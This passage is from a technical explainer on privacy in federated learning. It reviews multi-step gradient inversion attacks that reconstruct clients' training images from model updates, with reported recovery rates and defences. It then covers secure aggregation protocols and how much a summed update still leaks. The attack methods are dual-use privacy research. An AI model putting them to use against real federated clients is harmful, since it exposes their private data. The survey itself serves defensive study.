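If pⱼ is 0.02, O is 50 and Gⱼ is −4, the share is 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.10, or 5 examples out of 50. The server doesn't know pⱼ or O, but it can estimate them by running random inputs through the model. Dimitrov and colleagues made these estimates for both w₀ and the returned model, assumed that the values changed linearly between them, and applied the formula at each step.

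With 100 local steps on handwriting, the interpolation got 5.2 of 50 labels wrong on average, compared with 9.2 using only w₀. Using only the returned model did equally well in that case, but with 500 steps on colour photographs it got 15.7 wrong, compared with 8.1 for the interpolation. An attacker can't check the label counts, so it needs a method that works reasonably well in every setting.

### What the simulation recovered

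The main tests used FEMNIST, a dataset of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits and letters in 62 classes. Each of 100 clients had 50 images. The network had two convolutional and two fully connected layers and started with random parameters. Dimitrov and colleagues counted an image as recovered if its peak signal-to-noise ratio was above 20 decibels, which corresponds to a typical pixel error below 10% of the brightness range. The comparison attack treats the average update as a single gradient at w₀. "Known labels" means that the server knows how many images have each label, but not which batches the images were in.

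| Local training | Steps | Known labels: simulation | Known labels: ignoring the steps | Unknown labels: simulation | Unknown labels: ignoring the steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 epoch, batches of 5 | 10 | 42.3% | 37.7% | 37.2% | 35.7% |
| 5 epochs, batches of 5 | 50 | 63.1% | 13.7% | 51.9% | 12.5% |
| 10 epochs, batches of 10 | 50 | 63.8% | 11.8% | 55.0% | 10.6% |
| 10 epochs, batches of 5 | 100 | 65.5% | 8.3% | 48.5% | 7.2% |
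| 10 epochs, batches of 1 | 500 | 49.5% | 5.2% | 21.4% | 4.7% |

Testing only the older attack would overstate how well local training protects clients, because the update still contains a great deal of information. The network's largest layer alone has 518,400 weights, while the client's 50 images have 39,200 pixels in total.

With known labels, the simulation recovered more images after ten epochs than after one. On CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, recovery rose from 9.1% to 58.8%, using a slightly lower threshold of 19 decibels. Dimitrov and colleagues think this is because each image affects the update several times. Reshuffling also groups each image with different ones in each epoch, which may make it easier to separate. When clients kept the same batches throughout, recovery on FEMNIST fell from 65.5% to 60.7%, so they suggest fixed batches as an easy way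 to improve privacy slightly.

The attack was much less effective when the client took 500 steps on one image at a time. Wrong label estimates for 14 of the 50 images explain part of the drop, but even with known labels, recovery fell to 49.5% on FEMNIST and 12.2% on CIFAR-100. The weights have more time to move away from w₀, and with one image per step, the attacker has to guess the order of 50 separate steps in every epoch.

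The attack doesn't require the clients' exact training settings. In one test, clients trained for five epochs, and the server knew only the number of steps and images. Recovery was 63.1% with the correct number of epochs, 55.8% when the server assumed 10 and 52.0% when it assumed 50. In practice, the server usually chooses these settings itself.

Noise and pruning protected clients more, but made the model less accurate. Without a defence, the attack recovered 65.5% of images and the trained model was 70.1% accurate. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 reduced these figures to 48.0% and 68.9%, and a standard deviation of 0.03 reduced them to 17.2% and 66.1%. Randomly pruning half the gradient's entries was less effective than the larger amount of noise, with a similar loss of accuracy: the attack recovered 27.6% of images and the model was 66.6% accurate.

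### Replacing the simulation

Working backwards through hundreds of training steps takes a lot of memory and time. Zhu, Yao and Blaschko (2023) avoided this in *Surrogate Model Extension (SME)* by looking for one set of weights that could represent the whole path. (This is not the Zhu who introduced gradient matching in 2019.) In the one-parameter example, the average gradient was −3, which is also the gradient at w = 1, between the starting point of 0 and the end point of 3. A server that matched gradients there would recover x = 4.

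SME searches the straight line

ŵ = αw₀ + (1 − α)wₛ, with α between 0 and 1,

and adjusts α and the reconstructed images together until their gradient at ŵ points directly against the update. If the client's path bends within a plane, the gradient at one end of the line typically points to one side of it and the gradient at the other end to the other side. The gradient changes continuously, so somewhere in between it is parallel to the line.

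In more than two dimensions, the line between the client's starting and final weights may contain no point where the gradient is parallel to the update. If the weights follow a corkscrew path, for example, every gradient on the line can be 45 degrees off. But Zhu and colleagues found that on newly initialized networks, the gradients from a client's local steps lay almost entirely in one plane. After 50 steps, the cosine similarity between the update and the gradient was 0.87 at one end of the line and 0.98 at the best point on it.

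On CIFAR-100, 100 attacks on updates of 100 local steps took 1.6 hours with SME and 67.6 hours with the simulation. At 250 steps, the simulation would have needed 102 gigabytes of graphics memory, more than was available. SME's reconstructed images were also better on CIFAR-100 and nearly as good on FEMNIST. The simulation often matched the update more closely while producing worse images, so training on different data from the same w₀ can evidently produce almost the same final model.

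Song, Wang and Zuazua (2023), in *Approximate and Weighted Data Reconstruction Attack in Federated Learning*, took another approach, estimating the hidden updates by interpolation and giving some layers more weight than others when comparing them. Most of the later work here builds on SME. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *NL-SME*, since revised, let the stand-in weights leave the straight line and averaged the gradients at two nearby points. They also gave a bound on the error from using a single point:

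error ≤ L × d + r.

L is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change as the weights change, d is the average distance from the chosen point to the weights at which the client computed its gradients, and r is the error that comes from using batches instead of all the data. Local training is therefore harder to approximate when it moves the weights further. The main experiments by Dimitrov et al., Zhu et al. and Xia et al. all used a learning rate of 0.004, which keeps each movement small. A low approximation error doesn't guarantee that the attacker finds the right images.

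However, a larger learning rate doesn't necessarily protect the client. Zhu and colleagues attacked LeNet, an old and simple convolutional network, with a learning rate of 0.4. After 100 local steps, the simulation failed, reaching only 16.1 decibels, but SME still reached 24.2.

In *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning*, Ghosh and Bhattacharya (2026) averaged gradients at seven points along a curve, using a standard method for approximating integrals. To test this, they gave the attacker the real images and the full training path. An average over two points on a fitted curve matched a 100-step update about three times more closely than even the best single point on the path. That best point was 44% of the way along the path for 100 steps and 71% for 250, so an attacker couldn't choose it in advance.

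The table gives the average quality of reconstructions from CIFAR-100 clients that each hold 50 images. The networks are untrained and have two convolutional and two fully connected layers.

| Attack | Reported by | 100 steps | 250 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching at w₀ | Zhu and colleagues | 14.8 dB | 12.1 dB |
| Simulation | Zhu and colleagues | 19.5 dB | not enough memory |
| One point on the line (SME) | Zhu and colleagues | 21.7 dB | 18.3 dB |
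| Two points, not confined to the line | Xia and colleagues | 26.1 dB | 23.9 dB |
| Seven points on a curve | Ghosh and Bhattacharya | 26.5 dB | 23.2 dB |

At 100 steps, the typical pixel error falls from about 18% of the brightness range in the first row to about 5% in the last. Ghosh and Bhattacharya compared their attack with an earlier version of NL-SME, which scored 20.3 decibels at 250 steps in their tests. The revised NL-SME scores higher than their attack at 250 steps and lower at 100, but the two were tested on different samples of images, so it isn't clear which is better. Xia and colleagues' attack takes about 25 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

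### Later rounds and uneven data

All these attacks become less effective as the shared model improves. Dimitrov and colleagues' recovery rate on FEMNIST fell from 65.5% in the first round to 58.8% in the sixth and 38.4% in the eleventh. Without the penalty for differences between epochs, the eleventh-round rate was 7.4%.

The shortcuts degrade more than the simulation. Zhu and colleagues found that by round 20, the plane that had contained nearly all of each gradient could contain as little as 41% of it. The best point on the line then had a cosine similarity of only 0.60 with the update. At 100 local steps, SME's images had a signal-to-noise ratio of 16.2 decibels, below the paper's 18-decibel threshold for visible corruption, while the simulation's had 19.0. Xia and colleagues also found that the simulation had the better signal-to-noise ratio after 20 rounds.

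One reason for the decline, according to *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025), is that different examples produce more similar gradients in a trained model than in a new one, which makes it harder to tell which examples produced a gradient. Examples with the same label also have similar gradients. Ghosh and Bhattacharya tested this by reducing the number of classes in a client's data from 100 to 10, and every attack they compared got worse. Their own attack declined the least and scored 4.2 decibels higher than the earlier NL-SME with 10 classes. Many real clients have data from only a few classes, so tests that draw images from every class probably overstate the risk.

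Round 20 is early in training. Zhu and colleagues' model was about 40% accurate by then, and Google has trained Gboard models for thousands of rounds. The trend suggests that most updates in a long training run are harder to attack than those in the main experiments. But that doesn't protect clients in the first rounds, whose updates a curious server can keep. Zhu and colleagues suggest starting from a pretrained model to improve both privacy and accuracy.

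The size of the client's dataset also matters. Zhu and colleagues found that their reconstructions got steadily worse as the dataset grew from 50 to 200 images, and in 2023 they knew of no attack that could recover several hundred. Xia and colleagues found the same decline between 10 and 200 images, but their clients with larger datasets also took more local steps. When they fixed the dataset at 50 images, their reconstructions were best at 25 steps and got worse with more.

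### Larger models

The evidence is much weaker for the models that companies and hospitals are likely to use. When Zhu and colleagues attacked ResNet8, a small residual network, SME reached 27.3 decibels after 100 steps, but they had frozen the running statistics in its batch normalisation layers. Xia and colleagues also kept such statistics fixed in their tests, which can help the attacker considerably. One of the object detectors that had resisted Valadi and colleagues' attack under normal training became vulnerable when clients trained with these statistics fixed.

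Xia and colleagues also tested a vision transformer, but it processed each 28 × 28 image as a single patch, whereas transformers normally divide an image into many. They leave larger transformers to future work. On medical images of 64 × 64 pixels, with 20 images per client, their attack scored 18.5 decibels, only slightly above the 17.6 of an older method that uses an image generator. The attack scored 26.7 decibels on Tiny-ImageNet, but against a simple network with three fully connected layers.

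*Breaking the Privacy Promise* comes closer to current practice. It uses low-rank adapters on a pretrained vision transformer, with clients that each held 16 images and took only two to eight local steps. An attack that used an image generator improved as the number of steps increased, but that test included the added position information that makes the model's updates more revealing. Attacks without a generator did not improve with more steps.

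Valadi and colleagues conclude from their single-gradient tests that reconstructing images by gradient matching appears improbable for modern image models. The client took only one local step in these tests, so multiple local steps can't explain the result. If the attack can't recover an image from its own gradient, adding that gradient to others is unlikely to make recovery easier, although the gain from repeated epochs on small networks means this can't be ruled out. All the multi-step attacks above target images, so they don't show what multi-step updates reveal about text.

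Local steps also make it harder for the server to be certain that what it recovers is correct, as it can be with some attacks on FedSGD. In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) used ideas from error-correcting codes to recover 94 to 100% of ImageNet batches of up to 128 images from one FedSGD round. The server only had to observe an honestly trained network, and it could confirm each recovered image without seeing the original. The multi-step attacks above produce approximations and have no such check. Diana and colleagues tested their own certified attack on FedAvg clients with 1,024 records each. Even with specially chosen parameters, the attack became less accurate with more local training, and changes in the weights could be mistaken for records that weren't in the client's data.

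### Averages over a few clients

Dimitrov and colleagues also tested their attack when the server sees only the average of several clients' updates. The attack simulated each client separately, averaged the simulated updates and compared the result with the real average. With known label counts for each client and 100 local steps, it recovered 65.5% of the images from one client, 42.1% from two and 29.7% from four. The percentage falls, but the number of recovered images rises because the average covers more data. With 50 images per client, the attack recovered about 33 images from one client, 42 from two and 59 from four.

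## Secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum

In plain FedAvg, the server receives every client's update separately, but it can compute the new model with only two totals from the clients, the weighted sum Σₖ nₖΔₖ and the number of examples Σₖ nₖ. This is possible because the averaging rule is linear, meaning that it only adds up multiples of the updates. A median can't be computed this way, because it depends on how the individual updates compare with each other.

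Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. Google researchers Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) introduced the best-known version in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*. They designed it for phones, which often disconnect partway through, can usually reach each other only through the server, and whose users pay for the data they send.

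### Masks that cancel

Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask. One of the two adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so the mask cancels when the server adds the two messages. The clients do all arithmetic modulo a fixed number R, keeping only the remainder after division by R. If R is 100, then 130 becomes 30 and −128 becomes 72.

Suppose three clients have the updates 12, 30 and 7. Clients 1 and 2 share the mask 41, clients 1 and 3 share 77, and clients 2 and 3 share 58. In each pair, the lower-numbered client adds the mask.

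| Client | Update | Masks | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | + 41 + 77 | 130, which becomes 30 |
| 2 | 30 | − 41 + 58 | 47 |
| 3 | 7 | − 77 − 58 | −128, which becomes 72 |

The server adds 30, 47 and 72 to get 149, which becomes 49. This is also the sum of 12, 30 and 7.

The three messages reveal only this sum. The three masks have a million possible combinations, all equally likely. For any three updates that add up to 49 modulo 100, exactly 100 of these combinations would have produced the messages 30, 47 and 72. The messages are therefore no more evidence for 12, 30 and 7 than for, say, 49, 0 and 0.

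A real update is a long list of numbers. The client scales each one, rounds it to a whole number in a fixed range, and then masks it. R has to be larger than the largest possible sum, or the total would wrap around. In *DISAGG*, Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues (2026) report that the rounding has a negligible effect on the trained model if R is at least 2³², or about 4 billion.

### Agreeing on the masks

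Each pair of clients needs a mask with as many entries as the update, and sending all these masks would take far more data than sending the updates. Instead, each pair agrees on a short seed, and both clients expand it into the mask with a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that turns a seed into a long list of numbers that look random to anyone who doesn't know the seed.

The clients agree on seeds through Diffie–Hellman key agreement. One client picks a secret number a and publishes gᵃ, where g is a public value. Another picks a secret number b and publishes gᵇ. The first raises gᵇ to the power a, the second raises gᵃ to the power b, and both get gᵃᵇ, which they convert into a seed. They work in a mathematical group where nobody knows a feasible way to compute gᵃᵇ from gᵃ and gᵇ without a or b, so the server can pass the public values between clients without learning the seeds.

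### Clients that drop out

Suppose client 3 loses its connection before it sends its message. The server adds the two masked values it received and gets 30 + 47 = 77, but the remaining clients' updates add up to 42. The extra 35 comes from the two masks shared with client 3, which are 77 and 58 and add up to 135, or 35 modulo 100. Clients 1 and 2 could each report the seed they shared with client 3 so that the server can remove these masks. But in a large cohort, some of the clients asked for seeds might also drop out, leaving more masks to remove. In the worst case, recovery could take as many exchanges as there are clients.

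The protocol avoids this with Shamir's secret sharing, which splits a secret into shares so that any t of them reveal it and fewer than t reveal nothing. For t = 2, a client draws a random line whose height at 0 is the secret and gives each other client one point on it. If the secret is 25 and the line is 25 + 10x, the shares at x = 1, 2 and 3 are 35, 45 and 55. Any two points determine the line, but one point is compatible with every possible secret. For larger t, the client uses a curve of higher degree, and in practice it does the arithmetic modulo a prime.

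Before sending its masked update, each client splits its Diffie–Hellman secret among the cohort in this way. If the client then drops out, any t of the remaining clients can send the server their shares. The server rebuilds the secret, uses it to compute the seeds the missing client had in common with the others, and removes the leftover masks.

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016), an earlier, shorter description of the protocol, points out that this creates a new problem, because client 3's message may be late rather than lost. When 72 arrives, the server already knows the masks 77 and 58, so it can compute 72 + 77 + 58 = 207, which becomes 7, and learn client 3's update while still following the protocol.

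Each client therefore adds a second, personal mask, which it expands from another seed and also splits into shares. If the personal masks are 64, 19 and 25, the three messages become 94, 66 and 97. The other clients will help the server remove either a client's personal mask or its pairwise masks, but never both. If client 3 seems to have dropped out, the server adds 94 and 66 and subtracts 64, 19 and the leftover 35, which gives 42. If client 3's message of 97 arrives late, removing the pairwise masks leaves 32, which is its update of 7 plus a personal mask that the server cannot recover.

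For an honest-but-curious server, the full protocol takes four exchanges between the server and the clients:

1. Each client sends the server two public keys, one for agreeing on masks and one for encrypting messages to other clients. The server passes them on.
2. Each client splits its mask secret and its personal seed into shares, encrypts them for the other clients and sends them through the server.
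3. Each client sends its masked update.
4. The server announces whose updates arrived. The remaining clients send it shares of the personal seeds of clients whose updates arrived, and shares of the mask secrets of those whose updates did not. The server removes the masks and obtains the sum.

### Weighted averages

The server can compute FedAvg's weighted average without knowing how much data each client has. Each client multiplies its update Δₖ by its number of examples nₖ, appends nₖ to the resulting vector, and masks the whole vector. The server learns the sums Σₖ nₖΔₖ and Σₖ nₖ and divides the first by the second.

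In the earlier example of a weighted average, three clients had 10, 30 and 60 examples and updates of 2, −1 and 0.5. They would mask and submit the pairs (20, 10), (−30, 30) and (30, 60). The server would learn only the totals, 20 and 100, and compute the average, 0.2. It can handle a negative total by treating remainders in the upper half of the range as negative numbers.

### The exact guarantee

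The 2017 protocol protects clients even if the server pools what it sees with fewer than t of them, as long as everyone in this group follows the protocol. Bonawitz and colleagues prove that a simulator, given only the group's own updates and the sum of the other updates, could produce messages that no feasible computation could distinguish from the real ones. Anything the group can work out from the real messages, it could therefore have worked out from its own updates and that sum. If fewer than t clients send masked updates, the group learns nothing about the other clients' updates, not even their sum.

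The threshold t sets the minimum number of clients the sum must cover. For a server acting alone, Bonawitz and colleagues set t just above half the cohort. With 1,000 clients, t is 501, so the sum includes at least 501 updates and up to 499 clients can drop out. If the server may collude with up to 333 clients, they set t at 667, so the sum includes at least 334 updates from clients that aren't colluding.

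The theorem allows more collusion than this. With t = 667, the server could collude with 666 clients. If only one other client sent an update, the sum of the updates from non-colluding clients would be that client's update. The theorem would still hold, because the server would have learned nothing beyond the sum.

The same limitation is easy to see in the definition used by Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Capacity of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, for a protocol without dropouts. Write W for all the updates, S for their sum, W_C for the colluding clients' own updates, and V for everything the server and those clients see. The requirement is

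I(W; V | S, W_C) = 0.

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The terms after the bar are treated as already known, so the formula puts no limit on what the sum reveals. In the earlier example of a model with a separate weight for each word, the sum still shows that somebody in the cohort typed a particular word, but not who typed it.

The server still learns which clients took part and when each dropped out. But it can no longer attack an individual client's update, which rules out the source inference attack described earlier. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021) showed in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* that a server can defeat this protection by departing from the protocol, so the guarantee depends on the threat model.

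### What the protocol costs

With 1,024 clients and an update of about a million 16-bit numbers, each client transfers 1.73 times as much data as it would by sending the update unprotected. Most of the increase comes from the masked entries, which each need 26 bits because the sum of 1,024 16-bit numbers can be that large. This accounts for a factor of 1.625, and keys and shares add the rest. With 16,384 clients and an update of the same size, the factor rises to 3.62 because each client handles keys and shares for many more clients. If the update is 16 times as long, the factor for 16,384 clients falls to 1.98.

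Dropouts add a lot of computation for the server. It has to recompute one personal mask for each client that completes the protocol, but for each client that drops out, it has to recompute a pairwise mask for every remaining client. If 100 out of 1,000 clients drop out, that makes 90,000 pairwise masks, each as long as the model. The table shows the server's computing time in Bonawitz and colleagues' prototype for updates with 100,000 entries. The times exclude network delays and assume that clients drop out at the point that creates the most work for the server, after sharing their secrets but before sending their updates.

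| Clients | No dropouts | 10% drop out | 30% drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.0 seconds | 62 seconds | 143 seconds |
| 1,000 | 4.9 seconds | 181 seconds | 414 seconds |

In a cohort of 1,000, a client needed only 1.7 seconds of computation, but an aggregation takes longer because the server has to wait for enough clients to reply in every exchange. When the prototype ran between distant data centres, with 1,000 clients and almost no dropouts, one aggregation took 28 seconds.

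### Fewer masks

Each client can reduce its overhead by exchanging masks and shares with only some of the others. *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* does this in a protocol often called SecAgg+. Each client has a small random set of neighbours, so the client's overhead grows roughly with a power of the logarithm of the cohort size instead of in direct proportion to it.

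Shared masks have to link every client in the cohort, directly or through other clients. If clients 1 and 2 share masks only with each other, and so do clients 3 and 4, the masks cancel within each pair and the server learns two separate sums. *Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation With Heterogeneous Client Quantization* (Meel, Ulukus and Tamo, 2026) describes a similar leak in an earlier scheme, which groups clients so that those with slower connections can send less precise numbers. The server sees partial sums for each group, so if all but one of the clients contributing to a partial sum drop out, it sees part of the remaining client's update. The paper's own protocol also lets clients use different levels of precision, but reveals only one sum.

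Yi and colleagues worked out the minimum amount of masking needed when nobody drops out. With N clients, of whom up to c may collude with the server, the clients need

N(N − 1)/(N − c)

random numbers for each entry of the update. For three clients and one colluder, this is 3, so the example above already uses as few masks as possible. But for 100 clients and 50 colluders, it is 198, whereas a full-length mask for every pair requires 4,950. Their protocol reaches the minimum using only keys shared between pairs, and each client's upload is no longer than its unmasked update.

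These minimums apply to protocols that remain secure against an adversary with unlimited computing power, which Diffie–Hellman does not provide. Zhu, Wan and Caire (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning*, extended the analysis to clients that drop out. If s clients are missing when the server removes the masks, the others together send

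(N − s)/(N − s − c)

times the length of one update. With 100 clients, 30 possible colluders and 10 clients missing, this is 1.5 update lengths, divided among 90 clients. Earlier protocols of this kind fixed the number of tolerated dropouts in advance and paid for the worst case, whereas this cost depends on how many clients are actually missing. Setting up the keys is much more expensive. Each client sends every other client a message as long as its update, and Zhu, Wan and Caire proved that no protocol could reduce this total by more than half. The 2017 protocol avoids this expense by expanding short seeds, at the price of relying on computational assumptions.

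### Fewer exchanges

Another group of protocols reduces the number of times the server has to wait for clients. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of cryptographic methods for collaborative learning, protocols based on the 2017 design need extra exchanges because clients can drop out after sharing their masks. Several newer protocols have a small committee of clients handle these exchanges.

Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues (2025), in *Armadillo*, have each client hide its update x using a short secret key s:

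message = As + e + Δx.

Here A is a public matrix, e is a list of small random errors, and Δ is a scaling factor large enough for rounding to remove the errors. When the server adds all the messages, it gets A times the sum of the keys, plus the sum of the errors, plus Δ times the sum of the updates. To recover the sum of the updates, it therefore needs only the sum of the keys, which are much shorter than the updates.

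The committee can supply this sum because secret shares can be added. Suppose two clients hide the values 12 and 30 using the lines 12 + 5x and 30 + 8x. The first committee member receives 17 and 38 and reports 55. The second receives 22 and 46 and reports 68. The line through these two totals is 42 + 13x, so the server learns 42 but neither of the original values.

After a one-time setup, *Armadillo* takes three exchanges per aggregation, regardless of cohort size. It prevents malicious clients from blocking the result. The best earlier protocol with this property, ACORN-robust, takes 9 to 13 exchanges for 1,000 clients. Ma and colleagues chose *Armadillo*'s settings for at most 5% of clients dropping out and at most 5% being malicious.

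*OPA* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2024) reduced an ordinary client's part to a single message per aggregation. The server can then compute the sum as soon as enough clients and committee members have replied. *Willow* (2025) also needs only one message from each client but relies on a committee to check the aggregation. *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026) reduces that committee's work.

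Mehmood and colleagues don't use masks. Each client splits its whole update into shares for the committee, whose members add the shares and return the totals. For 100,000 clients and updates with 100,000 entries, this was 4.6 times faster than *OPA*, assuming 5G connections. But committee members have to download shares of entire updates. With a million clients and a million parameters, the fastest settings would require each member to download more than 12 gigabytes per training round, compared with about 32 megabytes in *OPA*. A larger committee could reduce each member's download to 269 megabytes and still be at least three times faster than *OPA*, but that is a lot of data for a phone.

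### Homomorphic encryption and several servers

Homomorphic encryption, such as the formula in *Armadillo*, lets a server add encrypted numbers without decrypting them. More traditional schemes, such as Paillier, can also produce an encrypted sum, but someone has to hold the decryption key. If the server held it, it could decrypt each update. The clients can split the key among themselves, but Bonawitz and colleagues rejected this for phones because generating the shared key requires either a resource-intensive protocol or a trusted third party.

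*One-Shot Secure Aggregation* (2025) combines homomorphic encryption with cancelling masks, so the amount each client sends does not depend on the number of clients. But the messages are about 12 times as large as the unprotected updates, and the experiments did not include dropouts.

The arithmetic is simpler with two servers that do not share what they receive. Each client splits its update into two random parts that add up to the update modulo 100, and sends one to each server. For the updates 12, 30 and 7, the first server might receive 85, 14 and 60, and the second 27, 16 and 47. Their totals modulo 100 are 59 and 90, which add up to 49, again modulo 100. Each server receives only random numbers, and clients don't have to exchange masks or stay online to remove them.

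In Zhou (2026), *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning*, the client and the second server generate one of the two parts from a key they share, so the client uploads only the other part, which is about as large as the original update.

If the two servers pool their data, however, they can recover every update. Ma and colleagues say that companies have consistently used a single server. They consider it rarely realistic for one company to run both servers and keep them isolated from each other. Using an outside operator adds engineering work and operational risk.

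## What one sum still reveals about a client

Even with secure aggregation, the server can analyse the sum. Dimitrov and colleagues' attack recovered images from averages over two and four clients. Most cohorts are larger, which should make each client's update harder to pick out. Two research groups have studied how much this helps, and their results seem to conflict. One estimated that with 20 clients, the sum reveals less than 5% of the information in a client's batch. The other found that with up to 90 clients, a server could tell with very few errors which of two possible updates a client had sent.

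### The average amount of information

Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, used mutual information, which averages over all the updates that the clients might send. For one round of FedSGD, they bounded the mutual information between one client's update x and the sum S of all N updates:

I(x; S) ≤ (d*/2) log(N/(N − 1)) + C₀d*/((N − 1)B).

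Here B is the number of examples in each client's batch, C₀ is a constant that depends on the gradients' distribution, and d* is the number of independent directions in which the gradients vary (the rank of their covariance matrix). This rank can't exceed the number of parameters and is often much smaller in a large network. The bound assumes that all clients draw their data independently from the same distribution.

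The first term is exact if the updates are Gaussian, meaning that they follow a bell curve in every direction. In each of the d* directions, the client's update then has some variance v, and the other clients' updates add up to noise with variance (N − 1)v. A standard formula for a Gaussian signal in Gaussian noise gives the information that gets through as

½ log(1 + v/((N − 1)v)) = ½ log(N/(N − 1)).

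Summing this over d* directions gives the first term. The second term accounts for real updates being only roughly Gaussian. It shrinks as (N − 1)B grows, because a sum over more examples is closer to Gaussian.

With d* = 1,000 and N = 100, the first term is 500 × log(100/99), or about 5 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms), which is about 7 bits. Both terms fall roughly as 1/N, so doubling the cohort roughly halves the bound. N is the number of clients that finish the round and don't collude with the server. If half of the 100 clients collude, the server can subtract their updates, and the first term rises to about 10 nats.

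The paper gives no value for C₀, so the full bound cannot be calculated. For batches of 32, the second term would add 0.3 nats if C₀ were 1, but 32 nats if C₀ were 100.

Elkordy and colleagues also estimated the leakage in experiments, using clients with random shares of MNIST or CIFAR-10. They repeated a round many times from the same model, with new random batches each time, and recorded one client's update alongside the sum. They then used a method called MINE, which trains a small neural network to tell matching pairs of updates and sums from mismatched ones. The better the network does this, the more the sum reveals about the update. With 20 clients and batches of 32 images, the estimated leakage for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 was below 5% of the batch's entropy (its total information content).

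Five percent of the information in a client's batch can be more than the entropy of a whole image. Elkordy and colleagues put the entropy of one CIFAR-10 image at 1,403 bits, so a batch of 32 has about 44,900 bits, and 5% of that is about 2,245. However, mutual information doesn't show whether the server could turn those bits into a picture.

The percentages also depend heavily on what the leakage is divided by. Raising the batch size from 16 to 256 lowered the CIFAR-10 figure from about 12% to below 1%, but the larger batch has 16 times the entropy, so the leakage in bits may not have fallen. For FedAvg with more than 20 clients, the figure was below 0.1%, but that is a share of the client's whole 1,000-image dataset. In bits, FedAvg leaked about as much as FedSGD. More local epochs increased the leakage, though less than proportionally.

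MINE estimates a lower bound on the mutual information, and even that estimate is hard to trust when the true value is large. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that without assumptions about the distribution, a guaranteed lower bound from k samples can hardly exceed 2 log k + 5 nats. With a million samples, that limit is about 33 nats, or 47 bits. A guaranteed lower bound of 2,245 bits would take more than 10³³⁰ samples. McAllester and Stratos accept that estimates without guarantees can still be useful, so the 5% figure may be roughly right, but it is not an upper bound on the leakage.

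### Telling two updates apart

Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, gave the server an easier task. The server knows two updates, x and x′, and knows that a particular client sent one of them. It has to decide which one from the sum alone. The other clients' updates act as noise.

Suppose a client's update is a single number, either 3 or 7, and the other clients' updates add up to a Gaussian random number with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The server can guess 7 when the total is above 5 and 3 otherwise. The two candidates are two standard deviations apart, so the server is wrong 16% of the time, whichever one the client sent. If they were six standard deviations apart, it would be wrong about 0.1% of the time.

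For a model with many parameters, the corresponding separation is

Δ = √((x − x′)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − x′)),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the other clients' sum. Differences between x and x′ count for more in directions where the noise is weak.

Ngo and colleagues derived a lower bound on Δ for the pair that is easiest to tell apart. Let d be the number of parameters and n the number of other clients, and suppose that updates can be any vectors of length up to r√d. Then:

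1. The variance of one update, added up over all d directions, is at most r²d. For the sum of n independent updates, the total is at most nr²d.
2. The average variance per direction is at most nr², and the direction with the least noise can't be above the average. Its standard deviation is therefore at most r√n.
3. Two updates of the maximum length that point in opposite ways along this direction are 2r√d apart.
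4. Dividing the distance by the standard deviation gives Δ ≥ 2r√d/(r√n) = 2√(d/n).

Shrinking everyone's updates by the same factor doesn't help protect a client, because the scale r cancels. Splitting the model into pieces and aggregating each one separately doesn't help either, because the server can combine the evidence from all the pieces.

A single-layer network for 28 × 28 pixel digits has 7,850 parameters. In a cohort of 90, the target's update is added to those of 89 other clients, and the separation is at least 2√(7,850/89), or about 19. A server would almost never confuse two updates that far apart. The bound falls to 1 only when n = 4d, which here means 31,400 other clients, and even then the server could get both error rates down to 31%, compared with 50% for guessing. A model with a million parameters would need four million other clients to reach the same bound. The Japanese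 Gboard model described earlier had 6,500 phones in each round.

Real updates may never include the extreme pair in this derivation, so Ngo and colleagues also ran the attack on simulated training. They split either ADULT (census records) or EMNIST Digits (handwritten digits) evenly and at random among 100 clients. The models had a single layer, with 210 parameters for ADULT and 7,850 for EMNIST. Cohorts had 60 to 90 clients, and the server saw only the sum from the first round, in which each client trained for one epoch.

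The server first simulated 25,000 client updates to estimate the mean and covariance of the noise. It then picked the two most separated updates from another set of simulations, 5,000 for ADULT or 1,000 for EMNIST. In each of 5,000 trials per starting model, it tried to tell which of the two the target client had sent.

On ADULT, both error rates could be as low as about 0.5% at the same time, and on EMNIST they were lower. Going from 60 to 90 clients made little difference, which is consistent with the formula, where the bound on the separation falls by only 19%. For ADULT with 90 clients, the bound is 3.1, which would allow error rates of about 6%. If the noise was close to Gaussian, error rates of 0.5% correspond to a separation of about 5, so the simulated updates included a pair that was easier to tell apart than the bound guarantees.

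Ngo and colleagues also expressed these results in terms of differential privacy, a formal limit on how much any observation can reveal. In the version they used, for any two updates x and x′ and any set of outcomes E,

Pr[E given x] ≤ e^ε × Pr[E given x′] + δ.

A small ε means that the server would receive much the same thing in either case, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. On ADULT, δ would have to be above 0.1 even with ε = 7, which allows one outcome to be about 1,100 times as likely under one update as under the other, so the guarantee is very weak. The true values may be worse, because 5,000 trials can't establish an error rate below about 0.0007, and the test therefore can't show an ε much above 7.

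### One ratio behind both results

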